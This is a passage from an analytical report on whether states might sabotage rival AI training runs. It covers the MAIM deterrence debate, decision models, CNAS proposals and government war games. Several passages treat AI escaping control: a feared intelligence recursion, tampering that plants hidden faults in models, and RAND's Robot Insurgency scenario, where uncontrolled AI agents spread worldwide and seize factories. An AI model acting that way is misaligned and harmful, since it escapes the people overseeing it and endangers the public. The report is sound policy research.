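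Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

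Bessent gave more than one version of the agreement. In one, humans would be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and in another it covered only "major" operations. The difference matters for cyber operations, where an agent may make hundreds of small decisions in an hour. Under either version, an officer who ordered the sabotage of a training run and approved each step would comply with the agreement.

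As of early December, neither government was known to have announced that the November round had taken place or that the incident channel was working. No public agreement between the two countries forbids either from disrupting the other's AI development. If a developer found an unexplained fault in a training run, its government could use a working channel to ask about the fault before deciding that it was an attack. But a denial would be hard to check, and asking would reveal that something had gone wrong. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

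## Whether the threat of sabotage deters or provokes

International law does little to stop a state from secretly sabotaging a rival's training run, so restraint may depend on what each government expects the other to do. Some strategists think the threat of sabotage could prevent conflict, because no government would try to dominate AI if it expected rivals to sabotage the attempt. Others expect the same threat to frighten governments into attacking early. No state has publicly adopted a policy of threatening sabotage, so the debate relies on theory, historical analogy and a few rough estimates.

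### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known proposal is mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang set out in *Superintelligence Strategy* in early 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's AI chief. They were concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restated the main premises in a reply to critics:

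- A state that alone had superintelligence could develop new weapons much faster than its rivals, and might even overcome their nuclear deterrents.
- Rivals could not rely on its promise to use the technology peacefully.
- The likeliest route to such a lead is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help. The developer could also lose control of the result, which would threaten everyone.
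- Frontier AI projects are easy to disrupt, because they need enormous data centres and fragile chip supply chains, and most laboratories have weak security.

If all this is right, states will sabotage a rival that gets too close, and a rival that expects this will hold back. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang imagined states escalating in steps, starting with spying on each other's projects. If they saw a threat, they could secretly degrade training runs, then openly disable data centres with cyberattacks, and finally destroy them with missiles. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar series of steps that also includes attacks on the chip supply.

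MAIM's proponents don't expect this arrangement to be stable without further measures. They want governments to tell each other which activities would provoke which response, and to learn to distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that only serves consumers. They would put data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people. They also want states to develop ways to verify what their rivals are doing, and to avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that the protection looks like an escalation.

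The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. Under MAD, neither side gains by striking first because the other could still strike back, whereas MAIM makes striking first the policy. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that this inverts the logic that kept the Cold War peaceful. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference and treat the nuclear comparison as a teaching aid. They say MAIM is closer to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

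That is a fair answer to the charge of a bad analogy, but it means that decades of nuclear peace, the best evidence for stability, can't support the doctrine, because the doctrine works differently. The Iranian case is a closer precedent, and its disputed delays and repeated attacks make it much less reassuring.

### A simple model of the decision to attack

A government that is thinking about sabotage has to weigh how strongly it believes that the rival is close to a decisive advantage, how likely the sabotage is to work, and what it stands to lose otherwise. In a simple model, it attacks if:

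**belief × chance of success × loss avoided > cost of the operation + expected retaliation**

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state would lose 1,000 units if a rival came to dominate it, that a cyber operation has a 50 per cent chance of preventing this, and that the state would lose 100 units from the operation and the expected retaliation combined. The state attacks if it thinks there is more than a 20 per cent chance that the rival is close to dominance, since at 20 per cent the expected benefit of attacking (0.2 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 100) equals the expected loss.

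A false alarm can push a state over that threshold. Suppose the state starts out believing there is a 10 per cent chance that a rival is close, which is too low to justify an attack. Its spies then report a warning sign, such as a sudden large purchase of chips. The sign appears 80 per cent of the time when a rival is close and 20 per cent when it isn't. Out of 100 rival projects, 8 of the 10 dangerous ones would show the sign, and so would 18 of the 90 harmless ones. The state should therefore raise its estimate to 8 in 26, or about 31 per cent, which is high enough for it to attack. Even though the state has reasoned correctly, 18 of every 26 such attacks would hit a harmless project.

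Now suppose the rival improves its security, which cuts the cyber operation's chance of success from 50 to 20 per cent. The state could bomb the data centre instead. That has an 80 per cent chance of success, but the bombing and the expected retaliation would cost 400. The table shows the benefit of each option minus its cost.

| Belief that the rival is close | Cyber operation, weak security | Cyber operation, strong security | Bombing |
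|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +50 | −40 | −160 |
| 60% | +200 | +20 | +80 |

A cyber operation is always a better choice than bombing when security is weak. When security is strong, the state does nothing until its belief reaches 50 per cent, and above that it bombs. In this example, better defences make an attack less likely but more violent if it happens.

Governments don't calculate this neatly, and the model omits the option of waiting for better intelligence. But it helps show where people disagree about MAIM, because most objections concern one of the model's terms.

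### Would the rival back down?

The model describes only the attacker. Deterrence also requires the target state to prefer stopping to being attacked, and Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubted that it would. A state whose programme is wrecked by a rival loses about as much as if it had halted the programme itself, so it may as well carry on.

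Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat could still push a developer towards safer methods. A state that threatened sabotage only against an intelligence recursion would leave its rival free to pursue other kinds of AI research. This is a good answer, but it makes MAIM depend on outsiders being able to tell the two kinds of research apart.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, put rough odds on the whole argument, assuming that the United States leads and China is the one threatening sabotage:

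- a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence
- if so, a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months
- if so, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war

Multiplying these gives about 25 per cent. The estimates are one researcher's judgement. Raising each by ten points would give 39 per cent, and lowering each by ten would give 15.

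On the same figures, the chance of serious Chinese attacks is 42 per cent (0.7 × 0.6), and in two-fifths of those cases the United States would not back down. That gives about a one in six chance of major sabotage followed by continued racing or a wider conflict. Even on this fairly sympathetic estimate, MAIM would fail dangerously about twice for every three times it worked.

Much depends on whether superintelligence would bring a sudden, overwhelming advantage. Mazarr expects it to arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields, with long waits while people test discoveries and build factories. In that case, no single moment would justify a war. *Superpowers and AGI*, an August report from CNAS, found that highly capable AI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to apply it usefully and at a reasonable cost. Delaney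 adds that even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable every nuclear weapon before a rival could respond.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that leading AI companies are planning for automated research, and that governments can't base their security on the hope that the companies are wrong. They are right that fear could be enough to cause an attack. But Mazarr saw little sign that either Washington or Beijing thought about AI in these terms, and a threat based on a danger neither government yet believes in will not deter much. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes the general point that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it.

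### Judging how close a rival is

A state can count a rival's chips and photograph its data centres, but these are imperfect signs of progress in AI. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary by Jason Ross Arnold, argues that new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data may matter as much and are much harder to see. DeepSeek's R1 model, which used better algorithms to compensate for limited computing power, surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Arnold also thinks progress could come in bursts too fast for spies to follow, and that development across many laboratories would strain any intelligence service's resources.

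Overestimating or underestimating a rival's AI program is dangerous. If China bought chips for a national cloud service, the United States might mistake the purchase for a race to superintelligence and attack. If American spies missed an important new design, they might not notice the danger until it was too late.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence has these problems, with or without MAIM. This is only partly convincing, because although poor visibility makes every race more dangerous, a wrong estimate leads to an attack only if the government is prepared to attack based on its estimates. Their reply works if states would sabotage each other anyway, because agreed rules could then only help. But if most governments would otherwise not sabotage each other, a doctrine of sabotage would create much of the danger it is meant to manage.

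AI development has no clear red line, a threshold that everyone knows will provoke a response, and this makes matters worse. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that MAD had one, since a nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else. Delaney describes how a state could expand its computing power and training runs a little at a time, so that no single step seemed worth a war.

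MAIM's defenders propose intelligence recursion as a red line. But people hand research over to AI gradually, and somebody would have to decide how much automation is too much. Another critic, David Abecassis, worried that a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, leaving no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections have the process taking months to years.

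They also argue that vague threats can work. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, without defining one, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. Delaney gives the example of Russian pilots near NATO territory, who are deterred although nobody knows exactly when a NATO country would shoot them down. In both examples, however, the uncertainty is about the response. A blackout or a jet in foreign airspace is obvious, whereas training an AI model is a normal commercial activity, and the disagreement would be over whether anything threatening had happened.

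Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state could use early, limited sabotage to warn a rival that it had gone too far. They also say that MAIM doesn't depend on the victim knowing who was responsible. These two claims are hard to reconcile. An anonymous attack might still work as a warning if the victim recognised it as an attack, but engineers may well blame a hidden fault on a bad chip and so miss the warning.

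### How much an attack would achieve

Recorded accidents have mostly delayed AI developers by minutes or days, and experts still disagree about whether Stuxnet set Iran back much. In the model, sabotage prevents less harm when the delay is short. If an attack would prevent only a tenth of the harm, or 100 units instead of 1,000, its expected benefit would be at most 50. The state would not accept a loss of 100 units for that, even if it were certain that the rival was close.

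Abecassis doubted that such limited damage would deter a determined rival. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without stopping the rival. The rival would have to spend money and effort on protection that it could have spent on research, and if it ignored repeated warnings, other states would learn how determined it was. *Against racing to AGI* adds that slower progress would leave researchers more time to solve technical safety problems. A few weeks of delay would provide little of these benefits, so they depend on a campaign lasting months, in which each new attack would give the victim another reason to retaliate.

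Dispersal would make a long delay harder to achieve. Mazarr notes that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that data centres are exposed, since the largest are too big and give off too much heat to hide easily underground. Both points can be true, because spoiling one training run may require reaching only one or a few sites, while stopping a whole country's AI development would mean hitting most of its sites and hitting them again as the owners rebuilt.

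Developers already have commercial reasons to spread training over several sites, as Google and OpenAI have done. A threat of sabotage would give them another reason, so the threat would probably weaken over time. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that better hardware and algorithms will have the same effect, because fewer chips would be enough to train a dangerous model, and concludes that this kind of deterrence is likely to be temporary. Hendrycks and Khoja hope only that MAIM would last for some years, until states could move to something they can verify.

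A state that is behind may also do better to steal its rival's model weights than to sabotage its training. With the weights, it can stay close enough that the rival never gains a decisive advantage. Delaney counters that China has less computing power, so it might not keep up even with the same models. Still, theft takes fewer resources than a campaign of sabotage, and states already know how to do it.

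### Whether laboratories should stay easy to hack

If cyberattacks stop working, a frightened state may resort to bombing. Delaney therefore argues that a government that prefers MAIM to an American race for superintelligence should not aim for the highest of RAND's five levels of laboratory security. Rivals could then see what American developers were doing and, if necessary, disrupt it without killing anyone.

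The invented figures above support part of this argument, because with strong security the only attack worth making was a bombing. But strong security also meant that a government had to be 50 per cent sure, rather than 20 per cent, that a rival was about to dominate it before any attack was worth making. Whether strong security is better overall depends on how often governments would be more than 50 per cent sure. If they rarely would be, the stronger defences would prevent many more cyberattacks than they would cause bombings.

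Weak security also creates risks that the model leaves out. A laboratory can't stay open to Chinese intelligence while keeping out criminals, North Korea and disgruntled employees. An intruder who can observe a training run might also be able to tamper with it, and the developer could then release an AI model with a hidden fault. An American company would also be unlikely to tell its investors that it had left its most valuable property poorly protected for the sake of international stability.

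Delaney lists the opposite policies for anyone who prefers American racing to MAIM: harden data centres early, prepare to distribute training, and commit to severe retaliation. Each set of advice is internally consistent, but a government that followed parts of both could suffer the drawbacks of both. Half-finished defences, for instance, would alarm its rivals without keeping them out.

### Spying that looks like an attack

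In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes to feel safer make another feel less safe, and the other's response seems to confirm the first state's fears. MAIM is particularly prone to this because it relies on espionage, which defenders can easily mistake for preparation for an attack.

Suppose that American hackers enter a Chinese developer's network only to find out how far its training has progressed. Chinese defenders discover the intruders but can't tell whether they came to watch, steal the weights or sabotage the training run, so it is safest to assume the worst. The developer moves its work to a more secure site and cuts off outside access. American analysts can then see only that the developer has suddenly become secretive, as they would expect it to just before a breakthrough.

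Hendrycks and Khoja's advice could make this cycle worse. They write that a rival that hardens its project and refuses to negotiate, despite intermediate attacks, would give others "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. But an innocent developer would also improve its security after an attack, and if other states treat that hardening as evidence of aggression, they could use it to justify more sabotage.

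Tolerating some espionage might ease the problem. Arnold notes that the United States and the Soviet Union gave each other some leeway to spy, though botched missions still almost led to dangerous escalations. But the knowledge a spy needs to judge a rival's AI progress may be enough to copy it, whereas a photograph of a missile silo did not help the other side build a missile. AI Frontiers describes the line between judging progress and copying it as a fine one, and the victim would have little reason to believe that the spies had not crossed it.

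Hendrycks and Khoja reasonably reply that the spying is already going on. It takes little to prompt intelligence agencies to watch foreign AI laboratories, or military cyber commands to prepare attacks on data centres. A doctrine would at least let governments discuss the limits. However, a declared policy of attack differs from routine preparation. Without such a policy, a defender who finds an intruder can still hope that the intrusion was routine.

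### Reasons to strike early

Sabotage becomes harder as a rival improves its defences, so a state that expects to attack at some point has a reason to do so early, even on weaker evidence. In the earlier example, a state with a belief of 25 per cent would gain 25 units by attacking now, while security is weak. If it waits a year, its belief might rise to 40 per cent, but stronger security could have cut the chance of success to 20 per cent. The state would then lose 20 units from a cyber operation or 80 from a bombing.

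The leader can make the same calculation. If it expects an attack, it may try to disable the laggard's cyber forces first, or rush to finish its model before the attack comes. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues warned that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mitre's Senate testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), described a more general danger that the quest for superiority would trigger conflict instead of deterring it.

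A formal model leads to a similar conclusion. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. In the basic version, cooperation brings the most economic growth, but the two countries end up sabotaging each other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes the rivalry even less stable. The result for repeated play is surprising, because playing a game many times usually makes cooperation easier. These results depend on the model's assumptions, which real governments may not share.

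Russia may have a stronger motive than China to strike early. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which argues for MAIM, notes that Vladimir Putin is unlikely to get superintelligence first. A country that can't win the race, or even stay close, has less to lose by disrupting it. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that Russia might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing the leading models. They present this as a reason to adopt MAIM's stabilising measures, but those measures rely on communication and shared limits on AI projects, and offer less to a country without a leading project.

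MAIM's mutual threat is also unequal because the targets differ in size. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, had about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. Disabling the American site would therefore remove about 14 times as much computing power, so on that measure the United States has more to lose if attacks on data centres become normal.

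Each country's ability to replace lost chips matters as well as the size of its sites. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, so China might take longer to replace what it lost. It also matters what each country could still do with its remaining sites, which a comparison of two buildings doesn't show. Arnold thinks American laboratories are easier to infiltrate than Chinese ones, although Chinese companies reveal a good deal by publishing their models' weights. China may therefore have larger targets to attack and a better view of them, while the United States has more computing power to fall back on. As a result, a threat that deters one country may do little to deter the other.

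### The CNAS report and strikes on data centres

The debate moved closer to practical planning in August 2026 with CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, by Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration. The paper considers what would happen if artificial general intelligence (AGI) were imminent or already existed. AGI generally means AI that matches human performance on a wide variety of tasks, a lower bar than superintelligence.

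Stokes made nine recommendations to US policymakers. Five concern general competition and resilience: balancing near-term and long-term AI investments, keeping American technology from aiding Chinese AI, countering authoritarian digital infrastructure, offering other countries democratic alternatives, and cushioning AGI's effects on society. The other four bear directly on sabotage. The United States should:

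- create diplomatic channels on AI with allies and China, with AGI on the agenda
- develop a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems
- hold an exercise on when and how to step in if China seemed likely to build AGI
- get ready to copy or steal the technology in case China has it first

The full report discusses what a "laggard state" might do, including sabotaging the leader's systems through physical infiltration or a cyberattack. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* that Stokes thought cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Stokes also considered bombing but called it the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, according to the French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*.

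Stokes went further at an online event on 3 September, saying the United States should start preparing for extreme measures, including state-backed espionage and military strikes on Chinese data centres, according to the Taiwanese news site SETN's *陸恐先實現「通用人工智慧」 前白宮官員：美應考慮軍事打擊或技術竊取* (2026). Stokes wanted agencies such as the Pentagon and the NSA to begin working out what intelligence they would need to justify such action.

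It is sensible to ask that question before a crisis, because a government that has thought about its standard of evidence is less likely to act on a single alarming report, and an exercise might persuade officials that a strike would fail. But planning can look like a threat to a rival. A Chinese military news page ran the story under the headline *鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), which calls the idea extremely reckless and says that an American think tank has proposed military strikes on Chinese data centers. Chinese readers who saw only the headline would not have known that CNAS is outside the US government, or that its recommendations include an exercise but no strike.

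Stokes also supports talking to China. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) summarises an article in which Stokes and Daniel Remler urged President Trump to discuss military AI with Xi Jinping and to seek measures that would prevent accidents without unrealistic limits on innovation. Governments can pursue diplomacy and contingency planning at the same time, as they did in the Cold War, though each makes it a little harder to win support for the other at home and abroad.

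### Inspection, agreed limits and stronger security

The main alternatives to sabotage work on different terms of the decision model.

| Approach | How it could prevent an attack | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Fewer false alarms | Inspectors may miss new algorithms or learn secrets |
| Agreed limits on AI development | The rival stays further from a decisive advantage | Each side needs proof that the other complies |
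| Stronger laboratory security | Sabotage is less likely to work | Rivals see less, and bombing may become the only option |
| A pledge not to attack | Less fear of a surprise attack | A state can break it without warning |

Inspection has the widest support. Hendrycks and Khoja favour checks on where chips are and AI-assisted inspection of data centres. Delaney recommends research on verification whether or not one supports MAIM. In the false-alarm example, halving the rate at which harmless projects look dangerous, from 20 to 10 per cent, would cut false alarms from 18 to 9 for every 8 correct ones. The state would still attack, because its belief that a suspicious project is a real threat would rise to 47 per cent. Better evidence prevents mistaken attacks only if it can also clear a suspected project, for example by letting inspectors confirm that its chips run a cloud service.

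Verification technology is at an early stage. Arnold objects that MAIM depends on verification tools that may not exist by the time they are needed. The same objection applies to inspection without MAIM. Even inspectors who counted every chip could miss a more efficient way of using the chips.

Agreed limits would give inspectors more time. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* defines breakout time as the time a state would need to build a dangerous system after breaking an agreement, and suggests that states could lengthen it by reducing their AI capabilities and infrastructure. A forbidden run that took 100 days with all of a country's chips would take about 400 days with a quarter of them. But if better algorithms halved the computation needed every year, the run would take only 100 days with that quarter after two years. Governments would therefore have to keep negotiating tighter limits.

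The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is a Cold War precedent for limiting technology to protect a balance between rivals. It restricted missile defences that might have undermined nuclear deterrence. But missile defences were government projects with a single purpose, while limits on AI would restrict private companies whose products earn large sums and have many peaceful uses.

Stronger security is the alternative that a country can adopt alone. Under Mazarr's proposed Resilient Equilibrium strategy, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. The United States would also improve its intelligence, keep up in AI development, and disperse and protect its AI infrastructure. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly want the United States to concentrate on surviving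 the arrival of AGI, however it unfolds, rather than on winning or slowing the race.

Much of the work these strategies require would be worth doing anyway, since laboratories and power companies also need protection from criminals. Hendrycks and Khoja mainly object that an opaque, heavily defended race would invite panic. Mazarr's answer is to combine protection with reassurance and better intelligence, but a country that hides and disperses its own AI projects will find it hard to reassure anyone about them. Neither strategy would do much about a rival that really was close to overwhelming power. Both rest on the judgement that a rival is unlikely to get that close, or that a resilient country could survive if one did.

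Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that governments will not accept inspection without pressure, and that the threat of sabotage could supply it. Events in 2026 give this some support. The United States and China, neither of which had publicly threatened to sabotage the other's AI, began talks and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents, but they have announced no inspections or limits on development. Governments seem willing to take easy steps without a threat, but they may need more pressure to accept inspections or limits. That pressure could also come from a serious accident that frightened both sides.

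## What crisis exercises show

No government is known to have had to decide whether to sabotage a rival's AI development, so researchers can only describe an imaginary crisis to officials and record what the officials recommend. Several exercises since 2025 have involved AI-enabled cyberattacks or a race for AGI. Such exercises are useful for exposing gaps in a government's plans, but they are weaker evidence of what it would do in a real crisis, and they can't show whether an attack would succeed.

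### How a tabletop exercise works

In a tabletop exercise, which doesn't touch any real network, a facilitator describes an invented crisis, players in assigned roles discuss what to do, and the facilitator tells them what happened next.

Many of the exercises on AI use RAND's "Day After" method, which researchers first applied to nuclear proliferation. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes an early cyber exercise, set in a conflict between Iran and the United States, that RAND ran six times in the first half of 1995. In the AI exercises, 10 to 16 people meet for two hours, usually as members of the cabinet-level committee that advises the president on national security. An expert briefs them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, and they discuss options that their imaginary staff have prepared. In a second turn the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and they reconsider.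 RAND analysts then compare the notes from several runs.

By October 2025 RAND had run nine scenarios 52 times in total, wrote Girven, who works on the series. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of games in the hundreds. Girven described the aim as preparedness, not prediction, and the method suits that aim. In one scenario, players wanted to disconnect the most vulnerable infrastructure but didn't know which infrastructure that was, so they fell back on the government's general list of critical sectors. Finding that gap is useful even if the players were not typical officials, because someone can now list the most vulnerable infrastructure.

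### A deadly attack with no known culprit

In the Robot Insurgency scenario, players learn that a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted systems across the United States, and that intelligence agencies can't tell who did it. A week later in the game, the agencies trace the attack to AI agents that nobody controls, which have spread around the world and begun taking over factories. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs with 50 players.

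The players' advice depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted China in a broad coalition. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks. A government can hardly mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation in the same week, so a wrong guess would be hard to undo. The players learned who was responsible in the second turn.

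The players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. None of these measures requires retaliating against a suspected state, but they do have side effects, and the players asked for better estimates of them.

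Players in Robot Insurgency said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would make them favour more aggressive action. But in three earlier CSIS games about a deadly cyberattack, uncertainty about the attacker's identity led to slower and more tentative responses, according to the account reposted by The Republic of Agora (2025). One participant in those games said, "We need to stall for time, yet take forceful action." Both caution and aggression are reasonable, because a state may need time to identify the attacker but also need to act before another attack.

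### A Chinese lead in AI

RAND's Two Moonshots scenario bears more directly on sabotage. In it, American intelligence agencies report that China has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has crossed what it considers the threshold for AGI and asks the government for support. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of the scenario.

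Players disagreed mainly about how much being first would be worth. Those who expected a lasting advantage gave more serious thought to options that could help American AI but destabilise relations with China. They also wanted to act so quickly that the government would have to bypass its usual procedures. Players who worried more about unsafe AI were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

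This fits the decision model in the debate over MAIM, in which a government that expects to lose more is more willing to attack, but it is weak evidence that officials would choose sabotage. Predd and colleagues write of actions to "counter China's AI progress", which could mean export controls as easily as a cyberattack, and they do not report in their summary how many players favoured each.

Another RAND scenario, Cyber Surprise, concerns a Chinese advantage in AI for cyber operations. The United States could respond by trying to steal the Chinese model, disrupting it, building an equal one or disclosing what it knows about the model. Disclosure would warn other countries, but it could also lead China to close the access American spies would need to steal or disrupt the model. Theft would leave the Chinese model working. Building an equal model would avoid an attack but take time.

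A finished model would also be harder to disrupt than a training run, because the developer may have copies of the weights in several places. Players in a two-hour meeting can't work out how likely disruption is to succeed, so they have to accept the briefing's estimate or guess. A generous estimate could make sabotage look like the obvious choice.

### Red Kraken

On 21 July 2026, members and staff of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China played the United States in a war game against an AI agent. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, the organisers had trained the agent on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. In the scenario, set in summer 2027, China surrounds Taiwan with a huge military exercise and prepares cyberattacks on the transport that American forces would need. The players learned at the start that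 Washington could not tell whether China intended coercion, a blockade or an invasion, according to Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026).

Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten possible targets. Five were traditional, such as ports and freight rail, and five involved AI or information, such as logistics software and false reports. A side won a target if it had three more tokens there than its opponent.

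| Move | American defence | Attack by the AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spread across transport and AI systems | West Coast ports, disrupted for about three to five days |
| 2 | Major transport sites, with commercial services exposed | Ports again, plus logistics software and IT services |
| 3 | Still spread widely | Undefended AI logistics software and the data behind it |

CSIS measured the agent's success mainly by how much time China gained while the Americans reopened ports and sorted out supplies. Time gained is also a sensible measure for an attack on a training run. In the third move, the agent switched from stopping systems to corrupting the information people used to make decisions. Its targets included training data, but for cargo-scheduling software rather than a frontier model.

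The rules help explain why the attacker did well. Suppose each side has 30 tokens (an invented number) and the defender puts three on each of ten targets. An attacker who knows this can put six on each of five targets and win them all. If the defender instead puts six on each of five targets and leaves the rest empty, the attacker can take the five empty ones with 15 tokens and use nine of the remaining 15 to win a sixth. Under these rules, an attacker that sees the defence before choosing can always find targets it can win, whether or not it is an AI. CSIS does not explain how it converted tokens into days of disruption, so the three to five days in the scenario can't serve as an estimate for a real port.

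CSIS overstated its result when it concluded that the game had shown how well a trained agent can mimic Beijing. Nobody compared the agent's choices with what Chinese commanders would do in the same position. CSIS noted that the attack on the ports resembled the work of Volt Typhoon, but an agent trained on past Chinese operations would be expected to produce similar attacks. Its training data also omits undetected operations. CSIS has an interest in a favorable conclusion, since it recommended that Congress fund more such games and work with think tanks such as CSIS.

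### Fourteen companies at the Pentagon

On 27 April 2026, the US Army brought executives from 14 technology companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, to the Pentagon for a half-day exercise to look for products and ideas, according to its *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026). In the scenario, an enemy in the Indo-Pacific used AI to attack Army networks continuously, changing its methods faster than human defenders could respond.

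The event was closer to a seminar than a simulation. Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* reports that each executive suggested how to handle the crisis and then took questions from officers and officials. The Army planned to try some existing tools in two cyber defence units and to start pilots within 30 to 90 days. Lieutenant General Eubank left with 19 points to work on, none of which was a product. The most important was how much risk the Army should accept from AI agents. Brandon Pugh suggested that the answer might depend on circumstances, with "a different risk appetite" in wartime.

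That idea matters because it would let agents act with less supervision just when a mistake could do the most harm. But the exercise is poor evidence that the Army needs to do this. The organisers told players that the attacks were too fast for people, which made a recommendation to rely less on people almost inevitable. Many of the executives also worked for companies that sell AI or cyber defence, so they were unlikely to advise the Army to buy fewer tools. Their experience is still valuable, and Eubank said that many had struggled with the same problems as the Army.

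### European officials and a model of their own

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on the three European sessions, which brought together senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Each had 15 to 20 people. In the scenario, criminals were using a friendly country's model to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. The players' own government had backed the model, a fictional one called FlowGPT.

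The officials spent much of their time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis. They had no independent way to judge the model and had to rely on its developer, whose interests differed from the government's. Acting against the company would also have meant admitting that public money had contributed to the problem.

In the second turn, another developer released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards. The government could pressure FlowGPT's developer, but it had no such influence over the new model. Sabotage would have a similar limit, because disabling a laboratory after it has published its weights would not remove the model from other people's computers.

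Officials also disagreed about whether to share intelligence only with a few trusted allies or more widely, perhaps even with potential adversaries. Limiting the group protects sources, but a model that anyone can download endangers everyone, and a country that learns about it late can't prepare. Negotiations during the crisis were too slow to settle the matter. Players in Robot Insurgency had a similar problem and wanted a back channel to China on rogue AI in place before they needed it. If it works, the incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to create in 2026 could meet part of that need.

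### How far the results can be trusted

Players in these exercises repeatedly face pressure to respond before anyone knows enough, and the government repeatedly depends on private companies for technical knowledge. Both findings are believable because real governments have the same problems. Seeing them in several exercises adds less evidence than it may seem to, because RAND's American and European exercises share a method. RAND's analysts also look specifically for capabilities and plans that players lack, so their reports will almost certainly list some.

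Players have to accept an exercise's premise, which can determine much of the result. The lawmakers in Red Kraken had to plan for a Taiwan crisis in 2027, although American spy agencies had judged earlier in the year that China was not planning to invade then. Preparing for an unlikely crisis makes sense, but players' alarm does not make the crisis any more likely. An exercise in which players are told that China is racing for AGI can't show how readily officials would believe it.

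The samples are small and unusual. Of the 50 players in Robot Insurgency, 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere and only 17 were current or former officials, 11 of whom played in the same run. RAND sought people who worked on AI or had shown an interest in it, so the players may take its dangers more seriously than the average cabinet member does. The record is also mostly American. The European sessions used a different scenario, so a difference between European and American answers could come from either the players or the scenario.

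Players in the same room also influence each other, so the number of groups matters more than the number of people. If all four Robot Insurgency groups had made the same recommendation, this would imply, at 95 per cent confidence, only that at least 47 per cent of similar groups would do so. For the six groups in Two Moonshots, the figure would be 61 per cent. RAND also made small changes to Robot Insurgency between runs, which probably improved the discussion but makes the runs harder to compare. Even *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), a report on biological weapons in the same series, drew on only ten groups and 119 players.

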